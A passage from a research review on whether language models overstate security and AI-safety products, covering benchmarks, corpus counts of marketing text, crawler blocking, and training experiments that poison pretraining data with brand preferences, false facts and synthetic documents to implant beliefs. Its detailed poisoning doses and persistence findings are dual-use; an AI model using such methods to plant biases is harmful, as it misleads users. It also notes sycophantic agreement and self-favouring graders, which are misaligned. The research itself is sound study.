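Prakash and colleagues judged answers partly against information from security vendors. They counted vendors as trusted sources, reasoning that such businesses depend on their customers' security. For questions about a specific product, they required only one source, the official documentation.

Grading answers against a company's official page is reasonable for questions about how to set up its app, since the company knows the steps, but it is a poor choice for questions about how well the app works. Suppose an antivirus company claims on its help page that its program "stops ransomware before it starts", and a model repeats this. A grader who relies on the page would mark the answer accurate. A more cautious answer that said the program misses some ransomware might lose marks because that information isn't on the page. The thoroughness score has the same weakness,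 because an answer counts as incomplete if it leaves out some of the benefits listed there.

The graders also used their own expertise, which makes this less of a problem. For instance, they cited complaints on Reddit to reject claims that antivirus programs do not affect battery life. For general questions, such as whether public Wi-Fi is safe, they consulted agencies that have no products to sell. This may be why they mostly caught overstatements about VPNs and login codes as technologies, for which independent guidance exists, and fewer about how well a named product performs. The count of 19 is therefore probably too low for claims that vendors make about their own products.

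### Newer models

The models that Prakash and colleagues tested are now old. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, built a larger and more recent test, *HelpBench*, from 450 questions that people had asked on Reddit. They chose 50 questions for each of nine topics and reworded them all, partly to make it less likely that a model had seen them in training. Many sound like a worried customer's questions, such as whether Authy, an app that generates login codes, is a good choice for privacy and security.

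Experts wrote a scoring sheet for each question. Answers earned points for including correct and important information and for avoiding harmful or false statements, and the score was the share of available points earned. The experts drew on product documentation here too, but also on other sources, their own knowledge and hands-on testing. A second expert checked every sheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, applied the sheets to 40,500 answers, five per question from each of 18 models. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.85 overall and 0.96 on the factual points.

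The average score was 82%. Answers about security tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, averaged 81%, and those about privacy tools, such as VPNs and ad blockers, averaged 79%. Scores were highest on questions about scams (88%) and lowest on questions about reporting or removing content (77%). The best model from each company or family scored between 76% (DeepSeek 3.2) and 86% (GPT 5.0) on privacy tools. These models therefore did slightly worse on products than on average, but products no longer stood out as a weak spot. The comparison with 2024 is loose because the questions, graders and scoring all differ. Despite the high averages, 14% of all answers scored below 65%.

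Every *HelpBench* scoring sheet has a criterion that deducts points if an answer "overstates the effectiveness or ineffectiveness of certain approaches". This criterion can't show whether answers are slanted for or against products, for three reasons. It treats overrating and underrating a product as the same fault. The instructions limit it to explicit and precise claims, such as one that gives a percentage. Meiklejohn and colleagues also report it only as part of a combined score for delivery, which includes faults such as long-windedness and an unprofessional tone.

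In one of *HelpBench*'s worked examples, a user describes destroying sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted folder and then shredding the folder. The method is flawed because moving a file can leave a recoverable copy in its old location, but the sample answer called it "thorough". The experts gave that answer 24 of 43 points, or 56%, and took off five points because it implied that the method was secure. They did not apply the overstatement criterion because the answer contained no precise claim. That criterion was worth only two of the 43 points, so a model that overstated a product's effectiveness every time would lose less than 5% of the score on this question, and a model that leans towards sellers could still score well on *HelpBench*.

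The example also supports one of the rival explanations, that models tend to agree with users. The user believed in the method and the answer agreed, although no company profited. If that tendency produced the answer, it would also favour sellers whenever users already believe an advertisement.

*HelpBench*'s questions, scoring sheets and grading instructions are public, so anyone could rerun the test and count overstatements separately, with one count for each direction and a definition broad enough to include vague praise.

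*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 270 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each model answered every question ten times, and three models graded the answers against checklists that researchers had reviewed. The team averaged the three graders' scores because two of the graders, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1, gave the highest marks to their own answers. GPT 5.5 gave good answers to 98% of the questions and Llama 4, an open model, to 47%. The commercial models could search the web, so their results reflect both their training and what they retrieved.

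Some old errors seem to have faded. The paper prints two answers to a user who assumed that a site must be safe because it used HTTPS, and both call this a common misconception. Other errors persist in weaker models. Llama 4 said that Google Workspace, Google's software for businesses, automatically deletes inactive accounts, which Google's documentation contradicts. This overstates the product, but the error cannot have come from the seller's documentation. Kim and colleagues did not count such overstatements separately either. Despite its low marks, Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models, and its answers agreed across repetitions for 97% of the questions.

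### AI safety products

No published study appears to have graded what models say about guardrails, AI-text detectors or other AI safety products. Everything above concerns older products such as VPNs, password managers and antivirus software, about which the web has decades of independent advice. Models may do worse on guardrails, which are newer and have had fewer outside tests.

*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) comes somewhat close. It compares what four AI developers publish about their responsible practices with what their own chatbots say when asked about them. Agreement between the two would show only that a chatbot repeats its maker's account, not that the safeguards work.

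*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Most guardrails and AI-text detectors are AI products, so the same bias could inflate models' estimates of how well they work, even for a product with no marketing.

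The method would transfer easily. A researcher could give a model two descriptions of a guardrail, identical except that one calls it AI-powered, and ask each time what share of attacks it stops. For AI-text detectors, the researcher could also grade the model's answers against independent results. For example, they could ask how often GPTZero wrongly flags a human-written essay and compare the reply with the tests on admissions essays. The question would need to name the version of the detector and the kind of essay.

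## Counts of marketing text in training corpora

Prakash and colleagues suspected that marketing in the training data had caused some of the overstatements they recorded, but like most outsiders, they could not inspect that data. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AboutMe* that developers sometimes describe their data preparation too vaguely for anyone to repeat it. Researchers therefore count what is in open corpora, most of which are built from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. These counts mainly cover written pages, because automated banner advertisements rarely end up in the extracted text.

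### A scale for commercial bias

People can't read billions of pages to identify the marketing. Researchers usually write labelling rules, have a large language model apply them to a sample, and use those labels to train a smaller model that needs less compute to classify the rest.

*PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) introduces a labelling model of this kind. It records 18 properties of a text, including commercial bias, which is rated on a five-step scale of how far commercial interests affect the text's objectivity and informational value. The last column below illustrates the scale for safety products and is not part of the rules.

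| Step | Examples in the rules | Possible case for a safety product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Academic papers, objective journalism | A government laboratory's test results |
| Minimal | Balanced product reviews | A magazine review that lists a VPN's faults |
| Moderate | Company blogs with useful information, sponsored articles of real value | An antivirus company's guide to spotting phishing |
| Heavy | Marketing articles disguised as information, very biased comparisons | A VPN company's list of the best VPNs, with its own first |
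| Pure marketing | Sales pages, brochures | A guardrail's sales page |

Under the rules, a text's rating depends on whether its tone is promotional, whether its main purpose is to inform or to sell, whether it mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and how openly it urges the reader to buy. The rating does not depend on who wrote or paid for the text. A sober white paper that admits a drawback could be rated "minimal" even if every figure came from the seller. The report that Evolv allegedly helped to edit might be rated "none". The scale probably misses much of the vendor content that is most likely to mislead a model about efficacy.

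To train the labelling model, Idahl and colleagues gave several leading commercial models an 8,000-word manual and had them label documents in 57 languages. About 35% of the documents were in English. People labelled only a small number of documents that the commercial models had refused to handle. The team then trained three small models to reproduce the labels.

Idahl and colleagues checked the result on 3,000 documents against labels from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. For properties with ordered steps, they used a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Confusing "none" with "pure marketing" counts 16 times as much as confusing two neighbouring steps. Their largest model scored 0.779 overall, ahead of much bigger general-purpose models. That score averages 17 properties, so agreement on commercial bias alone could be higher or lower.

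Idahl and colleagues did not compare their models' labels with human judgement. They acknowledge that their models and Gemini may share errors, which agreement between them would hide. This matters a lot for counting marketing text, because if language models tend to mistake white papers for neutral information, the small model and Gemini would agree on the wrong label.

They used the labels to audit 10,000 documents from each tier of Nemotron-CC, a training corpus that Nvidia released and sorted into five tiers by quality. The higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but even the top one contained documents with heavy bias or pure marketing, which the single quality score had not detected.

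The paper plots the share of promotional documents in a chart but gives no percentage in the text. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate a share to within about one percentage point, so sampling is not the main source of uncertainty. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for about 156 million documents from the corpus's high-quality part, so anyone can calculate the share directly. They have not tested whether removing promotional documents produces a better model.

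### Page formats before and after filtering

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give percentages for page formats, but not for bias. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl into 24 formats, such as product page, news article and tutorial, and measured how two widely used quality filters changed the mix. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

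| Format | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases and company blogs | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicles, such as "top 10" articles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
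| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Both filters cut the share of product pages by more than half, but listicles, the format used for self-promotional lists, kept nearly all of their share. The share of organisations' news fell fairly little under FineWeb-Edu but more under DCLM-fasttext. At least with FineWeb-Edu, pages that openly sell something seem more likely to be removed than pages that present the same claims as news or advice. The table doesn't separate self-promotional listicles from others, such as a magazine's list of the best beaches, so it can't show which kind remained.

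The filters also changed the amount of text that could counterbalance the marketing. Before filtering, the corpus had about six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. FineWeb-Edu raised that ratio to roughly 20 to 1, while DCLM-fasttext lowered it to a little over 2 to 1. Both filters increased the share of academic writing. Training on the FineWeb-Edu selection would therefore expose a model to proportionally more research and far fewer customer complaints.

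Each page has exactly one format, so the first five rows can be added together. They total 21.9% of the corpus before filtering, 11.4% after FineWeb-Edu and 8.2% after DCLM-fasttext. These totals are not estimates of vendor content, because they include some pages that don't come from vendors and may leave out some that do. Product pages include university course descriptions, and organisations' news includes announcements from charities and government agencies. A white paper may be counted as academic writing, and an influencer's sponsored post as a personal blog, which is the largest format at 22.9%.

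The small model that assigned the formats agreed with the large model it imitated on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% in the format where agreement was lowest. Wettig and colleagues calculated these figures only for the 79% of pages on which the large model was reasonably confident. Pages that mix two formats, as white papers do, are probably overrepresented in the other 21%.

### Which companies' sites the rules remove

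Developers usually apply simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and common English words before running any of these filters. Lucy and colleagues tested such rules on pages that Common Crawl saved from 10.3 million websites between 2020 and 2023. They grouped the sites by the words on their "about" pages and paired each "about" page with one random page from the same site. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations.

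The rules, which DeepMind had developed for its model Gopher, removed 40% of pages from the group whose typical words were "online" and "store". They removed 37% from the group with "products" and "quality", but only 20% from the group with "solutions" and "technology", one of the lowest rates among the 50 groups. They also removed relatively few pages from law firms and financial advisers.

Lucy and colleagues looked at some of the shops' pages that language filters had scored poorly and found that many were lists of product names and specifications, probably written to go with pictures. Technology companies plausibly keep more of their pages than shops do because they write in paragraphs rather than fragments. A security company that describes itself as a provider of "solutions" would probably be treated like a technology company, although the study did not look at security companies separately.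 Wettig and colleagues measured their 11.5% share of product pages after applying similar rules, so the share on the raw web is likely to be higher.

### Why the totals differ

Linguists also sort text by register, meaning the kind of situation and purpose it was written for. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) applied register labels to a corpus of 30 trillion tokens. In seven European languages, the largest group was "informational persuasion", whose most prominent member is "description with intent to sell". The group's share ranged from 31% of documents in German to 37% in Czech. In English, by contrast, the most common label was a plain description of a thing or person, at 33%.

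Oepen and colleagues' figure for German is not directly comparable with the 11.5% marketing share that Wettig and colleagues found in English, though it is nearly three times as large. The German figure is for informational persuasion, which includes other persuasive writing as well as sales text. It is also a share of documents, while Wettig and colleagues measured shares of text. If 30 of 100 pages are sales pages of 200 words each and the other 70 average 1,000 words, sales pages make up 30% of the documents but only 8% of the words.

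A document can also have more than one register label. In the previous version of the corpus, which *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes, 23.6% of the English documents did, so adding up the labels would count some documents more than once. One advantage of these labels is that the model that assigns them was trained on texts classified by people rather than by another language model.

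How a corpus is prepared also affects the counts. Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English. Blogs and encyclopedia articles had been the most common types of text in the previous version, and the researchers attribute the change at least partly to removing more duplicates. When Idahl and colleagues compared six European languages processed in the same way, commercial bias was among the properties that varied most between languages.

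The schemes would give different kinds of labels to the hypothetical white paper in which a vendor claims its product blocks 99% of attacks. The bias scale might rate it "moderate" or "heavy". Its format could be academic writing, organisational news or a product page, depending on the layout and wording. Its register could be description with intent to sell or plain description. None of these labels would be wrong, because each scheme measures something different, but adding or averaging them would not give the amount of vendor content. None of the schemes records the publisher's identity, which is the information most needed to answer the question about slant.

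### Who blocks the crawlers

A common explanation for commercial slant is that marketing is free to read, while independent research is behind paywalls or closed to crawlers. Prakash and colleagues proposed the paywall explanation. Studies of robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to skip, allow a partial test of whether blocking crawlers contributes to the slant.

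Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the files of websites that supply three well-known training corpora. They called text restricted if its site fully blocked the crawler of at least one major AI developer. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol, summarises the results. Restrictions were almost non-existent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the corpora and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Many more sites objected in their terms of service. These objections covered 45% of one corpus and often contradicted the site's robots.txt file.

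Sites with a lot of text are more likely to block crawlers than sites with little. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites with the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. A small vendor's site is therefore probably open to crawlers, but so is the blog of an independent researcher who tests its product.

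News sites provide the clearest evidence that blocking of AI crawlers depends on the kind of publisher. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites, a gap that popularity alone did not explain.

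Like the misinformation sites, vendors may benefit when their text spreads. When a chatbot summarises a magazine's review of an antivirus program, the magazine loses a reader, but the antivirus company gains a potential customer. Vendors also have a strong reason to leave their sites open to crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule against training may also remove a site from search.

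This is still an argument from analogy, because none of these studies compared vendors with product testers. A robots.txt file also does not always reflect a decision by the site owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* describes owners who get their rules from their hosting platform or copy them from elsewhere, and it cites an estimate that website software or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of the files. Some crawlers also ignore the files. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

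There is also evidence against the broader claim. The FTC's complaints, NIST's results on face recognition and many academic papers are free to read. Quality filters increase the share of academic writing, as the FineWeb-Edu figures show. If models' answers leave out independent tests, this may be because few exist or because few other pages repeat their results.

Blocking AI crawlers may exclude more of the independent writing about newer products than about older ones. Reviews of antivirus programs and VPNs from before 2023, when hardly any sites blocked AI crawlers, are already in the archives. Most commercial guardrails and AI-text detectors are newer, so much of the independent writing about them appeared while publishers were starting to block crawlers.

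The effect may also be stronger on training than on retrieval. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found specific robots.txt rules for OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in 19.9% of cases, but for its search crawler in only 4.9%. A review could therefore be missing from a model's training data and still turn up when the chatbot searches the web.

### Counting by publisher

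Publishers can be identified without a model judging the tone of their text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state media, the news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control each government has over its outlets. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for the outlets, checked the suggestions by hand, and ended up with 1,183. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb, an English corpus built from Common Crawl, and in its multilingual companion. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles.

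State media fell from 0.36% of pages in the English corpus in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those state media pages that came from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

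That is the best available illustration of how blocking could tilt a corpus towards interested parties even if they publish nothing extra. The size of the shift is less certain, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and the 2025 edition had just reclassified a large American broadcaster as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

The same method would work for vendors. None of the corpus studies described here contains such a count for safety products, although one may exist elsewhere. The count would need a list of companies and their current and old web addresses, because the makers of safety products merge and change names. Workado, for example, was previously called Content at Scale, and a list of current addresses could miss what it published before the change. A second list would cover independent testers, such as laboratories,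 universities and government agencies. Matching both lists to each year's crawl would show how much text each group supplied and whether the proportions have changed. Comparing the two groups' robots.txt files would also test the claim about blocking directly.

State media outlets mostly publish on their own sites, but much vendor content appears elsewhere, as press releases, contributed articles and sponsored reviews. To find it, researchers would also need to search the corpus for near-copies of passages from the vendors' own pages and for the phrases that publications use to disclose payment, though they would still miss undisclosed sponsorship.

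The other adjustment is to change the denominator. Li and colleagues note that a share of all news would be more informative than a share of all pages. For vendors, the relevant total is the number of pages that discuss the product. Here is an invented example for one guardrail in a corpus of 10 billion pages.

| Pages that mention the guardrail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's site | 9,000 | 45% |
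| On other sites, repeating the vendor's text | 6,000 | 30% |
| News, forum posts and other mentions | 4,800 | 24% |
| Reports of independent tests | 200 | 1% |

Vendor content is only 0.00015% of this corpus, but it is 75% of what a model could learn about the product. Matching addresses alone would find 45%. A researcher would then have to read a sample from each row, because many of the vendor's pages might be installation guides that make no claims about how well the product works.

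Part of this work could use existing labels. Idahl and colleagues labelled each document's business sector as well as its commercial bias, and one of the sectors is security and cybersecurity. Their release covers the Nemotron-CC pages and 365 million documents from PDF files, a common format for white papers. Anyone could calculate what share of the security documents is heavily promotional and compare it with other sectors. They estimate that labelling another million documents takes about ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The sector label would miss some safety products, since an AI-text detector sold to schools may well be filed under education or software.

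## Training experiments with one-sided text

Counting the marketing in a corpus does not show whether it changes what a model says, so researchers train otherwise identical models with and without a set of one-sided claims and compare the models' answers. Several teams have done this since 2024, though none used real marketing for a safety product. Most wrote the claims themselves because they were studying poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. Their results still matter for ordinary marketing, since why someone wrote a sentence does not affect how a model trains on it.

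### Brand preferences added in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, used 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and promoted one randomly chosen product from each pair. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, each with two answers, one favouring each product. For each pair, the team added 40 of the questions to the training text as short dialogues, with the answers that favoured the promoted product, and kept the other ten for testing. They did the same with 50 pairs of facts, always promoting the wrong answer, for example that California is larger than Texas.

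Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. The dialogues made up 0.1% of that text, or 100 million tokens. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the models, using ordinary examples of helpful and safe answers.

The team tested the models on ready-made answers instead of text the models wrote. For each held-out question, it took two opposing answers, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. The manipulation counted as successful on that question if the answer favoring the promoted product was more probable.

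By this measure, the dialogues shifted the models towards the promoted products and the wrong facts, and the shift persisted through both later stages of training. The shift showed no clear relation to model size. In one sample answer, the finished 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and supported the claim with false areas for both states.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different amounts of one-sided text. They reused three of the earlier pairs, promoting Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, each with a reason such as safety or cost, and used 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, with the added text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or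 0.1% of all tokens. They then did supervised fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, with none of the added text, and did no preference optimisation.

The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer for the promoted brand, so an unbiased model scores about 50%. The table shows the difference in percentage points from a model of the same size trained without the added text, averaged over the three pairs.

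| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
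| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The largest pretrained model favoured the promoted brands 52.5% of the time without the added text and 71.5% of the time with the highest dose of it, a rise of 19.0 points. After fine-tuning, the model scored 51.3% without the added text and 54.0% with it, a gap of 2.6 points before rounding. The largest model therefore kept about 14% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the smallest kept about 40%.

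A gap of 2.6 points amounts to a model changing its answer on one or two of the 60 test questions, so on its own it could be noise. In the two largest models, the highest dose also left a smaller effect after fine-tuning than a dose ten times lower. But all 15 results from fine-tuned models are positive, which suggests that a small preference remained.

The added text was very repetitive, which the percentages don't show. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. For that model, a dose of 0.1% was 52 million tokens, all drawn from 40 passages. If a passage has about 50 tokens, each one appeared about 26,000 times. At the lowest dose, each passage still appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data, compared with about 13 times in the smallest model's. That may be why the lowest dose affected the larger models more. No press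 release recurs 26,000 times in a corpus, especially after duplicates are removed, but a slogan or a figure could plausibly recur hundreds of times in different articles.

The passages used for the table were formatted like chat transcripts, with a label before each speaker's words. Marketing text rarely has such labels, so the results for passages without them are more relevant. At the 0.1% dose, these passages moved the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the transcripts did. After fine-tuning, the difference was −0.3 points, which is no measurable effect.

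Part of that drop may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its training passages but tested every fine-tuned model in chat format. A preference learned from unlabelled text might survive fine-tuning without showing up in a chat. But the change of format cannot explain everything, because in the smallest model the unlabelled text left a larger effect after fine-tuning (9.0 points) than the transcripts did. Even the unlabelled passages were questions followed by answers, closer to an FAQ page than to a white paper.

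These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the preference persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, at the same dose and after more stages of later training. Their added text was dialogue, which may have helped the preference persist, but the studies also used different fine-tuning examples and trained the models for different lengths of time. It is unclear which study better predicts what happens in a commercial model.

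### Which web text survives into a corpus

The amount of one-sided text matters only if such text gets into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this happens for reader comments. In a sample of 181,857 web pages saved by Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts a page's text kept the comments in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that kept their comments, 5.5% passed the rules, language checks and quality filter behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of crawled pages that would enter the corpus with a comment. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%).

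The 0.13% is a share of pages, while the doses in the training experiment are shares of tokens, so it is not equivalent to the highest dose even though the numbers are similar. The test comments averaged about 38 words. If a typical page has 1,000 words and 0.13% of pages contain one such comment, the comments make up roughly 0.005% of the words, which is closer to the two lower doses.

The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, because automated banner advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. On 10,000 pages that the team loaded in full, 5.6% of the slots contained text, but on inspection none of it came from an advertiser.

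These estimates exclude most vendor content, because Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and anything else that a site's owner chooses or approves. Extraction programs are built to keep a page's main text, so they should keep sponsored articles more often than comments.

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and about 65% of the brand claims remained in the rewritten text. This could make the provenance problem worse, because the rewrite would keep a seller's claim but remove the promotional tone that a filter, or the model itself, might have used to recognise it as marketing.

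### Sudden changes of answer

The text added in the brand experiments included no opposing claims. On the real web, a critical review may contradict a vendor's page. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied a mixture of conflicting claims using 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They paired each fact with a plausible false answer (the tiger instead of the cheetah) and wrote both in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this text alone, varying the share that was false.

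The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the text was false and 27–33% of the time when half was. When 90% or more was false, the rate exceeded 55% at every model size and reached about 64% in the largest model. Unclear answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% throughout, so the false answers largely replaced correct ones.

Contradiction therefore helped a good deal. But these models had already learned the facts in pretraining, which favored the true claims. A model has no such prior knowledge of a new guardrail, so an even split between a vendor's figure and an independent one might well produce a worse result.

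A model's preference on any one question typically stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then switched quickly. With entirely false text, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. If commercial models behave the same way, a check of one version is weak evidence of how the next will answer. An update trained on a few more copies of a vendor's claim could change an answer that had been stable for several versions.

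The training was harsh, though, and damaged the models, whose scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell sharply. When Churina and colleagues asked models to justify their false answers, the early versions gave coherent but wrong explanations, and later ones got stuck repeating themselves. A developer would notice that repetition, so the early versions are a better guide to what might reach users.

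### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can come to hold a false belief as firmly as ordinary knowledge, judging models by what they wrote. They studied this because safety researchers sometimes need models with known false beliefs for experiments. For each of 24 false claims, a language model generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team combined these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, an open chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, on the mix.

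The trained models applied the claims as well as repeating them. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false, or when another model argued against the claim over several turns. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were much less likely to persist.

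One of the 24 claims resembled vendor marketing. It concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that in reality won approval amid controversy and later came off the market. The synthetic documents described strong trial results and a unanimous vote by the US drug regulator's advisers. In sample answers, the model mentioned a "remarkable 37% reduction in functional decline" when asked a general question about how the regulator assesses drugs for rare diseases. Training on documents can therefore lead a model to state a flattering efficacy figure in its own words without being asked for it.

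Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made a belief take hold:

- *Number.* Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing more.
- *Variety.* Using many kinds of document made little difference to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. A vendor's claim that appears in a press release, a blog post and a buyer's guide has some of this variety.
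- *Source.* It made no clear difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests.
- *Warnings.* The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened the least plausible claims and had little or no effect on the others, even though the original model could recognise the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

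The results on sources and warnings suggest that models may not learn to discount sellers' claims on their own. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) had suggested that models come to trust sources that proved reliable earlier in training, but Slocum and colleagues saw no strong sign of this. An outright statement that a document is false had little effect, so a footnote saying that the vendor ran its own test probably has even less. The belief did not form in one variation, where Slocum's team trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. The model answered truthfully afterwards.

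Larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models lose more of a brand preference in fine-tuning. The order of training probably explains the difference. Slocum and colleagues trained finished chatbots and tested them straight afterwards, so no later training could weaken the beliefs. The false documents also made up half of the added text. In the earlier hypothetical guardrail example, the vendor's text appeared on 15,000 pages, more than the number at which these beliefs emerged, but those pages were scattered among 10 billion others.

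In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to compare claims learned in training with claims read in the prompt. When the original model went along with a false statement in its prompt, it almost always said where the statement came from. A model trained on documents about the statement asserted it as its own knowledge and was more likely to keep asserting it when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed.

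A vendor's figure learned in training may therefore be harder to correct than one from a retrieved page, although Sutradhar and Roger put bare statements in the instructions rather than web pages. They also found that training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. This is another sign that such concentrated training has side effects that a few marketing pages in a huge corpus would not have.

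### State media from corpus to answer

All the claims so far came from researchers or from language models. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), used text that an interested party had published. Their main case is China, where the ruling party's Publicity Department scripts some newspaper articles and approves others. The paper's six studies follow this material from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

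| Study | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the Chinese part of an open corpus for text shared with state-scripted or state-approved articles | 1.64% of documents matched, rising to almost 24% for some political keywords |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state phrases | The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word |
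| 3 | Continued the training of an open model on state-scripted news | Its answers favoured the government more than before in almost 80% of cases |
| 4 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Human raters found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time |
| 5 | Repeated this with questions from real users | The difference had the same direction |
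| 6 | Compared answers in English and the national language for 37 countries | Answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free |

In the third study, a training experiment, Waight and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, partly because its training data contained very little Chinese text. They trained separate versions of it further, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of a single type. The types were scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the added training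 changed nothing, 50% of the answers would be judged more favourable.

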